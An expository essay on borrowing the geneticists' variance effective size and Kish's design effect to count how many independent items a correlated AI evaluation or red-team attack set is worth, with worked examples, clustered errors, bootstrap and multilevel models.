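# Variance effective size as a count of independent AI evaluation items and red-team attacks

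## Effective size in genetics and the counting problem in evaluation

The variance effective size of a population is the size of an idealised population in which chance would shift gene frequencies as much as it does in the real one. Geneticists use it because a head count can mislead. If a few males father most of the young in a herd of several hundred, the herd loses genetic variation as fast as a much smaller one would. People who test AI systems have a similar counting problem. They run a model on several hundred prompts or attacks and report the percentage on which it misbehaves. The precision of that percentage depends on the number of independent tests, but often many of the tests are variants of one another.

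Suppose a developer reports that a model gave harmful answers to 50 of 500 prompts, a failure rate of 10 percent. The developer wrote ten templates and filled each with 50 different requests. One template hides the request inside a short story; another presents it as chemistry homework. A model's response to one request in the story template, whether it answers or refuses, will probably be repeated for other requests in that template. The 500 results therefore carry less information than 500 unrelated tests would.

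An item is one prompt, task or attack that the evaluator runs and scores once. Items that share a template, seed or parent attack form a family, so the developer above has ten families of 50. The nominal count, n, is the number of items run, here 500. The item pool is the larger set of possible items or families that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. The failure rate, p, is the share of that pool on which the model would behave badly.

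Evaluations of this shape are common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that benchmark builders generate their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so the nominal count overstates the information. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were harmful. How much more information 1,640 responses provide than 328 depends on how closely the five responses to each prompt agree, which readers cannot learn from the document. Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures from leading developers, and none gave the information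 about dependence that a reader would need.

### Why correlation widens the error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", which is the item pool under another name. A second draw of 500 items would have produced a somewhat different failure rate. The sampling variance measures how far the observed rate would move from one draw to the next. For a score that is either pass or fail, and for items that are independent of one another, it equals

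p(1 − p) / n.

When p is 0.1 and n is 500, the variance is 0.00018. The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.3 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from 7.4 to 12.6 percent.

The formula holds only if the items are independent. In general, the variance of a total is the sum of the items' variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different items. These covariances are zero for independent items, but when items tend to fail together they are positive and the variance is larger. Averaging reduces variance because chance failures on some items offset chance passes on others, and this happens less when items fail together.

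The within-family correlation, rho, measures how strongly the outcomes of two items from the same family are related. Suppose rho is 0.3 for the developer's templates and different templates are independent. At a failure rate of 10 percent, once one prompt from a template elicits harm, the chance that another from the same template will do so rises from 10 to 37 percent. Prompts from the same template therefore behave noticeably alike, but far from identically.

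A correlation of 0.3 within families makes the variance of the number of failures 15.7 times what it would be under independence, a ratio that survey statisticians call the design effect. The 500 items contribute 500 × p(1 − p), which would be the whole variance if they were independent. Each of the ten families also contains 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, and each pair adds 0.3 × p(1 − p), so the 24,500 pairs together add 7,350 × p(1 − p). The standard error rises from 1.3 to 5.3 points, and an interval computed by the same rough method stretches from about zero to 20 percent.

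The 0.3 is only an illustration, but errors of similar size occur in real evaluations. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it grew by a tenth. Repeated sampling of the same problem can cause even larger errors. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes a case with 256 samples per problem in which treating the samples as independent would make the reported interval roughly eleven times too narrow.

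### Drift in an ideal population

The same formula is fundamental to population genetics. A gene can exist in several variants, called alleles, and an allele's frequency is its share of all copies of that gene in a population. Frequencies change partly by chance, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. This chance component is called genetic drift.

Rogers (2024), in *How Drift Affects Heterozygosity*, explains genetic drift with urns. The first holds 50 balls, some red and some white, representing the parents' gene copies. Someone takes a ball at random, puts another of the same colour into a second urn and returns the original to the first. After 50 draws, the second urn holds the next generation. If half the balls in the first urn were red, the share in the second will probably be close to half but seldom exactly half. The third urn is filled from the second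 in the same way, so the share of red balls keeps changing at random from one generation to the next.

This is in essence the Wright-Fisher model, after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. The population has a fixed size, each generation replaces the last completely, and every gene copy in the new generation is a random draw, with replacement, from the old one. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, concedes that the model lacks biological realism and values it because the mathematics is easy. If an allele has frequency p in one generation, the variance of its frequency in the next is

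p(1 − p) / N

for N single gene copies. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so N individuals hold 2N copies, and the variance is p(1 − p) / 2N. The first version is the formula for independent pass or fail items with N in place of n. A draw from the urn is red or white as an item is pass or fail, and drift in an ideal population is ordinary sampling error.

Real populations depart from the urn, mostly because parents leave very unequal numbers of offspring. The variance of the frequency is then some other number, V, usually larger than the model predicts. The definition of variance effective size comes from putting the real V into the ideal formula and solving for the size:

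N_e = p(1 − p) / V for single copies, and N_e = p(1 − p) / 2V for paired ones.

For an allele at a frequency of one half in a population of 100 animals, V would ideally be 0.25 / 200, or 0.00125. If V is actually twice that, 0.0025, then N_e is 0.25 / (2 × 0.0025), or 50, which means the allele's frequency drifts as much as it would in an ideal population of 50 animals.

### Flies in bottles and a hundred parents

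Estimating the variance in the definition requires many repetitions of the same generation. Peter Buri obtained them in an experiment published in 1956. He kept fruit flies in more than a hundred separate bottles, with eight males and eight females as the parents in each bottle in every generation, and followed two alleles of an eye-colour gene for 19 generations. All the flies at the start carried one copy of each allele, so each allele began at a frequency of one half in every bottle. The allele frequencies in different bottles then drifted apart. Heterozygosity within bottles (the chance that two gene copies are different alleles) fell from 0.5 to about 0.2.

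Sixteen flies carry 32 gene copies. An ideal population with 32 copies would have had a heterozygosity of about 0.28 after that time, and Rogers shows that the curve for 32 fits the data poorly. A curve for 18 copies, or nine flies, fits well. Some accounts of the experiment give an effective size of 9 and others give 11.5, because Buri ran two series. The 18-copy curve fits the first, and a curve for 23 copies, or 11.5 flies, fits the second. In both series, allele frequencies drifted as fast as they would in an ideal population with between half and three quarters as many flies. This agrees with the other fly experiments of the period, for which *Estimation of the effective size in D. experimental populations* (Nozawa, 1970) gives ratios of effective to actual size of 56 to 83 percent.

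Few biologists can keep a hundred replicate populations, and in the wild other forces, such as selection, also move the frequencies. Waples (2022), in *What Is Ne, Anyway?*, therefore prefers to compute effective size from the number of potential parents and the mean and variance of their offspring numbers. In one worked case 100 parents produce 100 offspring. Each offspring has two parents, so the mean is two per parent. If chance alone decided who reproduced, the variance would also be about two, and the effective size about 100. Waples sets the variance at 5. For a population of constant size the formula is

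N_e = (2N − 1) / (1 + variance / mean),

which gives 199 / 3.5, or 56.9. Waples then simulated 20 generations of such a population many times over, and the spread of allele frequencies grew on average as the theory predicts for that size. The case shows how little inequality it takes. Nobody in this population monopolises reproduction, and yet more than two fifths of the head count is gone.

N_e can also be larger than the head count. If every parent leaves exactly two offspring, the variance is zero and N_e is 199, almost twice the number of animals, because such even reproduction is less random than drawing from the urn.

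That result would be absurd if effective size meant the number of animals that bred, which Waples describes as a common misreading. When reproduction is random, about one parent in seven leaves no offspring, and the number that bred is about 13 or 14 percent below the effective size. When the variance in offspring number is five times the mean, the number that bred is about 14 percent above it. In an otherwise ideal population of 50 males and 500 females, about 384 animals breed and the effective size is 182. Waples's article grew out of a colleague's objection to an earlier statement by Waples that effective size determines the rate of drift. The colleague argued that drift comes first and effective size is a concept for measuring it. Waples likewise calls effective size "just a number", whose units are ideal individuals that don't exist.

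Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, introduced effective population size after noticing that unequal numbers of surviving offspring make a population behave like a smaller one. Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, describe Wright's example of a breed of nearly 700 horses with an effective size of about two dozen, mainly because breeders favoured a few stallions. The standard formula for unequal numbers of males and females, 4 × males × females / (males + females), gives about 24 for a hypothetical herd of six stallions and 694 mares. In 1954 James Crow separated variance effective size from inbreeding effective size, which matches the chance that two gene copies share a parent. The two are equal in an isolated population of constant size but can differ in others.

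### From gene copies to prompts

A template with 50 prompts resembles a popular stallion because it supplies a large part of the sample and its peculiarities recur throughout that part. The failure rate corresponds to the allele frequency, and the nominal count to the head count. The analogy is looser in one respect, since a gene copy passes on its allele unchanged (mutation aside), while two prompts from one template can have different outcomes. Rho expresses how alike those outcomes tend to be. The warning about breeding parents also applies here, because the number of templates is not itself the effective count. The developer's effective count would be ten only if all the prompts from a template always passed or failed together, and 500 only if the template made no difference.

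An evaluator also lacks replicates like Buri's bottles. A developer usually has one evaluation and must work out the variance from the family structure and an estimate of rho, much as Waples works it out from offspring numbers. No published work appears to apply variance effective size to AI evaluation under that name, but the field already uses the same arithmetic in the design effect and in the effective sample size of the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

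Evaluators could respond to correlated items in three ways. They could report a single count matched on variance, which is the number of independent items that would have estimated the failure rate equally well. They could model the correlation statistically and publish the resulting interval without a count. Or they could report how many distinct kinds of attack they tried, because an untried kind may succeed however many variants of the others have failed.

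## The case for one count matched on variance

A reader who learns that a model failed on 50 of 500 prompts wants to know how far to trust the 10 percent failure rate. A standard error of 5.3 points is informative only to people who are used to standard errors. The developer could instead write that the 500 prompts measured the rate about as precisely as 32 independent ones would. More readers would understand this, since most have some sense of how little a poll of 32 people can establish.

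That figure is the effective count, n_e, and it follows from the geneticists' definition once a failure rate replaces the allele frequency. If V is the variance of the observed failure rate across repetitions of the whole evaluation, each with ten new templates, the effective count is

n_e = p(1 − p) / V,

which is the number of independent items whose failure rate would vary by the same amount.

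### Equal families

The sum over pairs that gave the developer's design effect works for families of any size m. Each item has m − 1 relatives, so the n items form n(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the variance of the number of failures is n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)rho]. Dividing by n² turns this into the variance of the failure rate, and the definition then gives

n_e = n / [1 + (m − 1)rho].

The term p(1 − p) cancels, so the failure rate affects the count only if rho changes with it. For the developer's ten templates, the bracket is again 15.7, so n_e is 500 / 15.7, or 31.8.

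Kish published this formula in a 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Interviewers save on travel by questioning several people in one neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. The term in brackets is the design effect, and n divided by it is Kish's effective sample size.

Researchers who study language models already use this count. Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same ratio of p(1 − p) to the actual variance and applies it to texts that share an author. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The 2,400 responses had an effective size of 407. The same correction reduces the several thousand questions about industrial maintenance in the *DiagnosticIQ* benchmark (2026) to an effective size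 of about 130.

### Correlation by copying

Kish's formula uses rho as an input without deriving it. In genetics, two gene copies are alike because they descend from the same ancestral copy, and rho has a similar origin in a simple model of prompt writing.

Let each template have an outcome of its own, which is a failure with probability p. Each prompt written from the template keeps that outcome with probability a. Otherwise it draws afresh, and fails with probability p whatever the template's outcome was. Two prompts from one template are certain to match only if both of them kept its outcome, which happens with probability a × a. In every other case at least one of them drew afresh, and the two are independent. The correlation is therefore

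rho = a².

The developer's rho of 0.3 corresponds to an a of about 0.55, so the 500 items count as 32 even though prompts keep their template's outcome only slightly more than half the time.

Geneticists call two gene copies identical by descent when both are copies of one ancestral copy. Toro, García-Cortés and Legarra (2011), in *A note on the rationale for estimating genealogical coancestry from molecular markers*, use a thought experiment to explain why the probability of identity by descent is also a correlation. Each gene copy among the founders of a population gets a unique label, which its descendants inherit. Each founder label is then marked as allele A with probability p, or otherwise as the other allele. Two descendant copies carry the same founder label with probability f, in which case their alleles always match. If their labels differ, their alleles match by chance with probability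 p² + (1 − p)². Only shared labels produce covariance, which equals f × p(1 − p), so the correlation is f.

When failures are rare, two prompts often have the same outcome by chance. At a failure rate of 10 percent, two unrelated prompts have the same outcome 82 percent of the time, because both usually pass. Two prompts from one of the developer's templates have the same outcome 87 percent of the time. An evaluator who saw only those two percentages might conclude that templates hardly matter.

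The model extends to longer lineages. If an attacker rewrites a prompt and then rewrites the result, each step keeps the previous outcome with probability a. The correlation between any two items is a raised to the number of steps on the path between them in the lineage. Siblings are two steps apart and cousins are four, so when a is 0.55, siblings have a correlation of 0.3 and cousins have one of 0.09.

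### Any pattern of relatedness

Most evaluations are less tidy than ten equal families. The general formula needs the correlation between every pair of items, set out in a matrix R with ones on the diagonal, and the weight w that each item has in the score. The weights sum to one. If all items have the same chance of failing, the variance of the score is p(1 − p) multiplied by the sum, over all pairs, of the two weights times their correlation. In matrix notation,

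n_e = 1 / (wᵀRw).

In *Effective Sample Size*, Leinster defines the quantity for any estimate of an average as the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the estimate. This ratio need not be a whole number, so a result such as 31.8 prompts can be exact.

In a plain average every item has weight 1/n, so wᵀRw is the mean of all the entries of R. The developer's matrix has 250,000 entries. The 500 on the diagonal are 1, the 24,500 for pairs within a template are 0.3, and the rest are 0. Their mean is 0.0314, and its reciprocal, the effective size, is 31.8. An average correlation of about 0.03 therefore removes more than nine tenths of the nominal count of 500.

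Forest geneticists use the same average. The coancestry of two trees is the probability that a gene copy drawn from one and a copy drawn from the other are identical by descent. In *Status number*, Lindgren and Kang sum the coancestries of all pairs in a population, each multiplied by the two trees' shares of the gene pool. The sum includes each tree paired with itself, as the diagonal of R does. The total is called the group coancestry, a term the geneticist C. Clark Cockerham introduced in 1967. Its reciprocal is an effective number of gene copies. Each tree carries two copies, so half of that is an effective number of trees, which Lindgren and Kang call the status number. Two full siblings have a status number of 1.33, so they represent as much of the original forest as one and a third unrelated trees.

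Cockerham also showed in 1969 that the variance of an allele's frequency in such a group is p(1 − p) times the group coancestry. Lindgren, in *Quantitative Genetics, Coancestry and Status Number*, notes that this is the binomial variance for as many unrelated trees as the status number. The formula for n_e is the same, with items in place of gene copies.

Geneticists don't agree on what to call the result. *Spatial genetic structure, genetic diversity and pollen dispersal in a harvested population*, on an Amazonian palm, equates Cockerham's variance with the ideal one and calls the answer the variance effective size. Lindgren uses that name only for the amount of drift in each generation. An ideal population of 100 animals has a variance effective size of 100 in every generation, but after ten generations its status number is only about ten, because relatedness accumulates. Lindgren and Mullin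 (1998), in *Relatedness and status number in seed orchard crops*, describe status number as a measure of current relatedness only. An evaluator wants to know about all the correlation that has built up since someone wrote the seed prompts, so n_e corresponds more closely to status number than to the effective size per generation.

### The narrowest round

Automated red-teaming often proceeds in rounds. Suppose a team writes 20 seed attacks, and a program generates 5,000 variants, each from a randomly chosen seed. Suppose at first that every variant has exactly the same outcome as its seed.

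The average correlation is then the probability that two draws from the 5,000, with replacement, trace back to the same seed. The two draws avoid hitting the same variant with probability 1 − 1/5000. Two different variants have different seeds with probability 1 − 1/20. The probability of a shared origin is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/20)(1 − 1/5000) = 0.0502,

and the effective count is 19.9. If the program gave each seed exactly 250 variants, the count would be 20.

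Every further round adds a factor of the same form, and as long as the numbers are not tiny, the probability is close to the sum of the reciprocals. One twentieth is 0.05 and one five-thousandth is 0.0002, so the count depends almost entirely on the smallest round, even if that round comes later. For example, a team might write 1,000 attacks, keep 20 at random to save money, and expand those into 5,000. The 20 kept attacks are all different, so the count would again be 19.9, and the 980 discarded attacks would add nothing to it. Population geneticists call this effect a bottleneck. A species that falls to 20 animals for one generation still lacks the genetic variation it lost long after its numbers have recovered.

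Exact copying is the worst case. When a is 0.55, the 5,000 variants of 20 seeds count as 66 independent items, because variants that draw afresh restore some of the variety, much as mutation does in a population. The count also depends on the shape of the lineage. Suppose the program makes ten children of each seed and then 25 grandchildren from each child, and the team runs only the grandchildren. Each of the 5,000 items then has 24 siblings, with a correlation of 0.3, and 225 cousins, with a correlation of 0.09. The effective count is 5,000 / (1 + 7.2 + 20.25), or 176. An evaluator who measured the correlation of 0.3 between siblings and applied it to all items from the same seed would report 66. A record of each item's parent is enough to avoid this mistake.

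### Unequal families

Many published versions of Kish's formula use the mean family size for m. Kaur defines m that way, and Anglin cites Kish for the view that the mean is a reasonable approximation, but it can be a poor one. If one of the developer's templates had 410 prompts and the other nine had ten each, the mean would still be 50 and the formula would still give 31.8, while the correct figure would be 4.9.

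The error arises because the number of correlated pairs grows with the square of family size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces the mean with the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This size-weighted mean is the average size of a randomly chosen item's family, and survey statisticians and econometricians have used it for decades. For the lopsided evaluation it is 338, which makes the design effect 102.1. The two means are closer in ordinary data, but the difference still matters. Noonan grouped about 14,000 sentences from a language-processing data set by source document. The documents had three to 197 sentences each, with a mean of 14.8 and a size-weighted mean of 26.4.

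A count of 4.9 from ten templates is wasteful. The plain average gives 82 percent of its weight to one template, so the evaluator can raise the count by changing the weights. Leinster gives the example of estimating the national average body weight from three men from Mali, two of them brothers. A plain average gives the brothers' family too much influence, and counting the brothers as one man gives it too little. The best weights lie in between and depend on how strongly brothers' body weights are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, each brother would get two sevenths of the weight in the average and the unrelated man three sevenths, and the three men would count as two and a third independent men.

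The largest count any weighting can achieve is the sum of the entries of the inverse of R. For separate families, this is the sum of m / [1 + (m − 1)rho] over the families. The template with 410 prompts contributes 3.3 and each of the small ones contributes 2.7, for a total of 27.6. The large template gets 12 percent of the weight. An evaluator who doesn't know rho can average the ten templates' failure rates equally and get almost the same count, 27.5.

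All these averages estimate the same failure rate only if a template's size is unrelated to how often it succeeds. If the large template elicited harm 2 percent of the time and the small ones 15 percent, the plain average would be about 4 percent and the average over templates about 14. Noonan found a smaller difference in a set of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, where weighting the questions equally instead of the solutions lowered the share of scores below a cutoff from 89.1 to 84.1 percent. This reweighting changes what the number describes, and a higher effective count doesn't justify that change. The evaluator has to decide which pool the rate refers to before choosing weights for their precision.

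Leinster also describes cases in which the best-weighted count exceeds the number of items. This happens when two items are negatively correlated, because their errors tend to cancel. More surprisingly, it can also happen when no correlation is negative. In an example from the statistician Morris Eaton, the middle one of three observations is equally correlated with the other two, which are independent of each other. As the correlation rises from zero to 0.5, the count falls from three to two. It then climbs, reaching ten at a correlation of 0.7, where the weights are 1.5, −2 and 1.5.

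With a negative weight, a harmful answer to the middle prompt would lower the model's reported failure rate. No evaluator should publish such a score, and the result depends on knowing the correlations almost perfectly. The remedy is to require nonnegative weights. If the correlations are also nonnegative, wᵀRw is at least 1/n, so the count cannot exceed the number of items. Eaton's three observations would then count as two.

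### What one number is for

The count's main attraction is its familiar unit. A summary can report 32 independent prompts without explanation, whereas a design effect of 15.7 means little to readers who don't know the term. The count also helps with intervals. Anglin simulated classifiers that were right 90 percent of the time, with about 30 texts from each of 20 people and a correlation of about 0.1. Intervals that used the effective count instead of the nominal one contained the true rate in 93 percent of the simulations, and a further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7 percent. For the developer's ten templates, the same correction would reduce the effective count from 31.8 to about 24. Kaur warns that the substitution is only an approximation and should not be used in exact binomial formulas, but still includes both rho and the effective count in a proposed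 template for reporting red-team results.

A common unit also lets readers compare evaluations that are structured differently. With a rho of 0.3, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts from 20 templates has an effective count of 65, while one of 300 prompts from 100 templates has an effective count of 188. The second benchmark has fewer than a sixth as many prompts, but it would take nearly three times as many independent items to estimate a failure rate as precisely as it does.

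Effective sizes in genetics can vary widely with the method used, which is a reason for some caution about such comparisons. In *Methods to estimate effective population size using pedigree data*, Leroy, Mary-Huard and colleagues (2013) computed effective sizes for 140 breeds of dog, sheep, cattle and horse by six methods, and the average ranged from 93 to 4,425. The highest came from the formula that uses only the numbers of breeding males and females, which ignores most of what makes animals in a breed related. Lindgren and Kang report a Danish spruce orchard of 100 clones with a status number of 70, a variance effective size of 237 and an inbreeding effective size of 18. Effective counts of evaluations will be comparable only if evaluators define families, estimate rho and weight items in the same way, and evaluators should report those choices with any count they publish. The 407 in *Who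 Gets Named*, for instance, applies to rates and not to comparisons between the four models, because all four answered the same prompts.

The count is probably most useful before anyone runs the evaluation. A developer who wants a standard error of two points at a failure rate of 10 percent needs an effective count of 0.09 / 0.0004, or 225. At a rho of 0.3, the same 500 prompts can fall far short of that or meet it:

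| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective count | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15.7 | 31.8 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.3 | 385 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.0 | 500 | 1.3 |

With 50 prompts per template the developer would need 71 templates and 3,550 prompts to reach the target.

Adding prompts to existing templates soon adds little to the effective count. As m grows, the count approaches the number of families divided by rho, which is 33.3 for ten templates with a rho of 0.3. The developer is already at 31.8, so another million variants would add less than two. The same limit applies in Leinster's opening puzzle, where pollsters want the precision of 100 independent people but can afford to visit only ten places. If the correlation within a place is 0.05, they need to question 19 people in each.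 If it is 0.1 or more, they can't reach that precision however many people they question.

Templates usually cost more to write than variants do to run. Survey planners have a formula for this tradeoff, in which the best family size is the square root of (cost of a family / cost of an item) × (1 − rho) / rho. If a new template costs as much as 20 runs and rho is 0.3, each template should have about seven prompts. Noonan cautions that rho may change when families grow or the collection method changes. A developer should measure rho on families of roughly the planned size.

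Tree breeders plan with their count in a similar way. Lindgren and Kang describe a project in Ontario that had to choose 350 jack pines from more than 32,000 for the next breeding population. For the same status number, a procedure that weighed expected growth against relatedness always gave more growth than fixed limits on each family. Software researchers have started to report the count alongside a design's sensitivity. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the number of independent pairs its repeated trials are worth and the smallest effect they could reliably have detected.

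### The design effect under another name

A survey statistician could fairly object that none of this needed genetics. The count is n divided by the design effect, and the lineage with several rounds is a multistage sample, for which statisticians already have formulas. Wright's effective size is 34 years older than Kish's book, but this does little to answer the objection, since Kish later pointed to a similar ratio of variances from the end of the nineteenth century. An evaluator who prefers survey terms will get the same numbers with them.

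The objection is right about the arithmetic, but the genetic framing adds a way to fill in the correlation matrix. Five hundred items have 124,750 pairs, far too many correlations to estimate separately from one evaluation. Survey statisticians usually assume a single correlation within each cluster. A pedigree gives a finer pattern, in which siblings are more alike than cousins and every correlation depends on one unknown, a. Programs that generate attacks can log the parent of every variant with little extra work, so the pedigree may be complete. Geneticists have also studied for decades how far a head count can overstate effective size after a bottleneck, and developers who advertise thousands of generated attacks have reason to look for the round with the fewest parents.

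Evaluators have to estimate the value of a from results, because they cannot take it from genetics. A parent animal passes on each of its two gene copies with probability one half, so a geneticist can work out coancestry from the pedigree alone. No such law fixes how often a paraphrase keeps the outcome of the prompt it came from, and the probability will differ between a change of synonyms and a translation into another language.

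Developers also have much less data for estimating how closely two prompts are related. Thousands of genes pass down the same pedigree, and each gives separate evidence of how closely two animals are related. When Toro and colleagues simulated 200 related animals, estimates from 10,000 genetic markers accounted for almost all the variation in pedigree coancestry, and estimates from 100 markers accounted for about 69 percent. A developer who runs a prompt once on one model gets a single pass or fail.

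## The case for modelling the correlation without a count

An evaluator can state the error of a failure rate without choosing a value for rho. The developer's 500 results come in ten groups, and the differences between the groups show how much the failure rate might change if someone wrote ten new templates. On this view, an evaluator should estimate the error from those differences and publish an interval, and the effective count is an optional summary.

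Suppose the story template produced 28 of the developer's 50 failures, four other templates produced 11, 6, 3 and 2, and the remaining five produced none. Evaluators have three common ways of turning such numbers into an interval.

### Products of deviations

The clustered standard error, which Miller brought to language-model evaluation from the social sciences, is the ordinary standard error with a correction for pairs of related items:

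SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score of item i, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same family.

At a failure rate of 10 percent, a pair of failures contributes 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, a pair of passes contributes 0.01, and a failure paired with a pass contributes −0.09. For unrelated prompts these contributions average zero, but when failures are concentrated in a few templates their sum is positive. The contributions from the developer's 24,500 pairs sum to 659. Dividing by 500² gives 0.00264, and the ordinary variance adds 0.00018. The square root of the total is 0.053, so the standard error is 5.3 points, the same as for a rho of 0.3.

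A shorter calculation gives the same answer. At the average rate, each template would have had five failures. Subtracting five from each template's number, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 704, and 704 / 500² is again 0.0028. This method allows rho to differ between templates, but it assumes that the templates are independent. With few families it tends to underestimate the error; *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 as the standard minimum.

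Clustering was one of five recommendations Miller made in 2024. The others were to report a standard error with every score, average several answers to each question to reduce noise, compare two models question by question, and work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Clustering tripled the standard error on DROP and barely changed it on RACE-H. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the naive one.

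Others have since used the formula. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals and reports both naive and clustered intervals. The correction does no harm when there is little correlation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and found a median ratio of 1.000 because prompts rarely recur. By contrast, in one measurement described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every response as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

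### Resampling whole families

The bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling the templates instead of using the formula. The developer draws ten templates at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. All 50 results from a template are included each time it is drawn. The developer computes the failure rate of this artificial evaluation, then repeats the process several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the resulting rates.

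For these data, the bootstrap interval runs from about 2 to 22 percent. An interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors either side of 10 percent runs from −0.4 to 20.4 percent, which includes negative failure rates, and those are impossible. The bootstrap interval is asymmetric because the data are skewed. The story template can turn up three times in one draw, which pushes the rate far above 10 percent, but no draw can push it equally far below.

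Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The job site Indeed replied in 2026 that such cases are common in practice. In its simulation of 200 inputs with five runs each, bootstrap intervals from resampling whole inputs contained the true accuracy 95.2 percent of the time. Intervals from a normal approximation were almost the same width and contained it 94.7 percent of the time. The bootstrap's advantage was therefore convenience, since the same procedure works for skewed costs or for agreement scores that have no simple formula. Chandrahas's *evalci* (2026) provides the bootstrap as a function that takes an ordinary table of results.

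A variant also resamples the results inside each drawn family. It was too cautious in Indeed's simulation, with coverage of 98.9 percent. But in the simulation of texts from 20 people, Anglin found that resampling whole people gave coverage of 91.7 percent, and resampling their texts as well raised it to 94.7 percent. These results are compatible because Indeed simulated at least 100 groups with a correlation of only 0.025, while Anglin had a few large groups and a correlation of about 0.1. Ten templates of 50 prompts are closer to Anglin's case, so the interval from 2 to 22 percent is probably too narrow.

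### A failure rate for every family

A multilevel model describes how the correlation arises. Each template j has its own failure rate pⱼ, and

log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] = μ + uⱼ,

where μ sets the general level and uⱼ is the template's own effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the odds keeps every rate between 0 and 1. Given its rate, a template's prompts fail independently, and they are correlated only because they share uⱼ.

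Fitting the model estimates μ, σ and all ten template effects together. If the templates differ by more than chance would explain, σ is large and the interval for the overall rate widens. Estimates for individual templates move towards the general level, especially for templates with few prompts, an effect called partial pooling. A template with no failures in five prompts gets an estimate above zero because other templates did produce failures. The overall failure rate is the average of the template rates, not the rate at uⱼ = 0, which describes a typical template and would be much lower here because half the templates never failed.

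Most evaluators who use these models fit them by Bayesian methods. They state in advance which values of μ and σ are plausible, then update this prior distribution with the data. In their paper on *HiBayES*, software from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach over Miller's. They argue that the normal approximation needs 20 to 30 results per group, which are often too expensive to collect when evaluating AI agents.

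Their main example does little to support the case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions correctly, and their 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 49 percent. They call the ordinary standard errors much narrower and potentially misleading, but one standard error is always narrower than a 95 percent interval. The ordinary 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 50 percent, so with this many questions the two methods agree.

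The evidence for small evaluations is better. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with grouped questions. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval, both of which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate as often as it should have. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. But in further tests with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the normal ones.

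A multilevel model can also help an evaluator decide what data to collect next. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, fitted such models to results from 22 language models. The average score was about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the tables task, the language models answered each question fairly consistently but varied more from question to question. On the fallacies task, more of the variation was between repeated answers to the same question. Extra questions would therefore help more on the tables task, and extra repeats would help more on the fallacies task. The multilevel models also gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but required further assumptions about the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that uses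 Bayesian intervals during an evaluation and stops testing an item or task once its interval is narrow enough.

Not everyone accepts the move to Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package that uses only methods without priors, but it argues that evaluations published with no measure of uncertainty are the bigger danger. Adding an interval, with or without priors, would improve those evaluations.

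### Trouble with 31.8 prompts

None of these methods needs an effective count, and adding one may mislead readers, who will treat it as a number of trials. A 10% failure rate on 31.8 prompts would mean 3.18 failures, which no evaluation could produce. Software can often evaluate an exact binomial formula at fractional values, but the formula's guarantee applies only to whole numbers of independent trials. Rounding to 32 does not solve the problem, because the number of failures among 500 correlated prompts does not follow a binomial distribution for any number of trials.

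The count also looks more certain than it is. In the developer's data, the story template contributes 529 to a sum of squares of 704. If that template had produced 14 failures instead of 28, the effective count would have been 71 instead of 32. A reader who sees only "32 independent prompts" can't tell that the figure depends heavily on one template. The clustered standard error has the same weakness, since it would have fallen from 5.3 to 3.1 points in the same case. A Bayesian multilevel model handles this better, because its interval for the failure rate allows for the uncertainty in σ.

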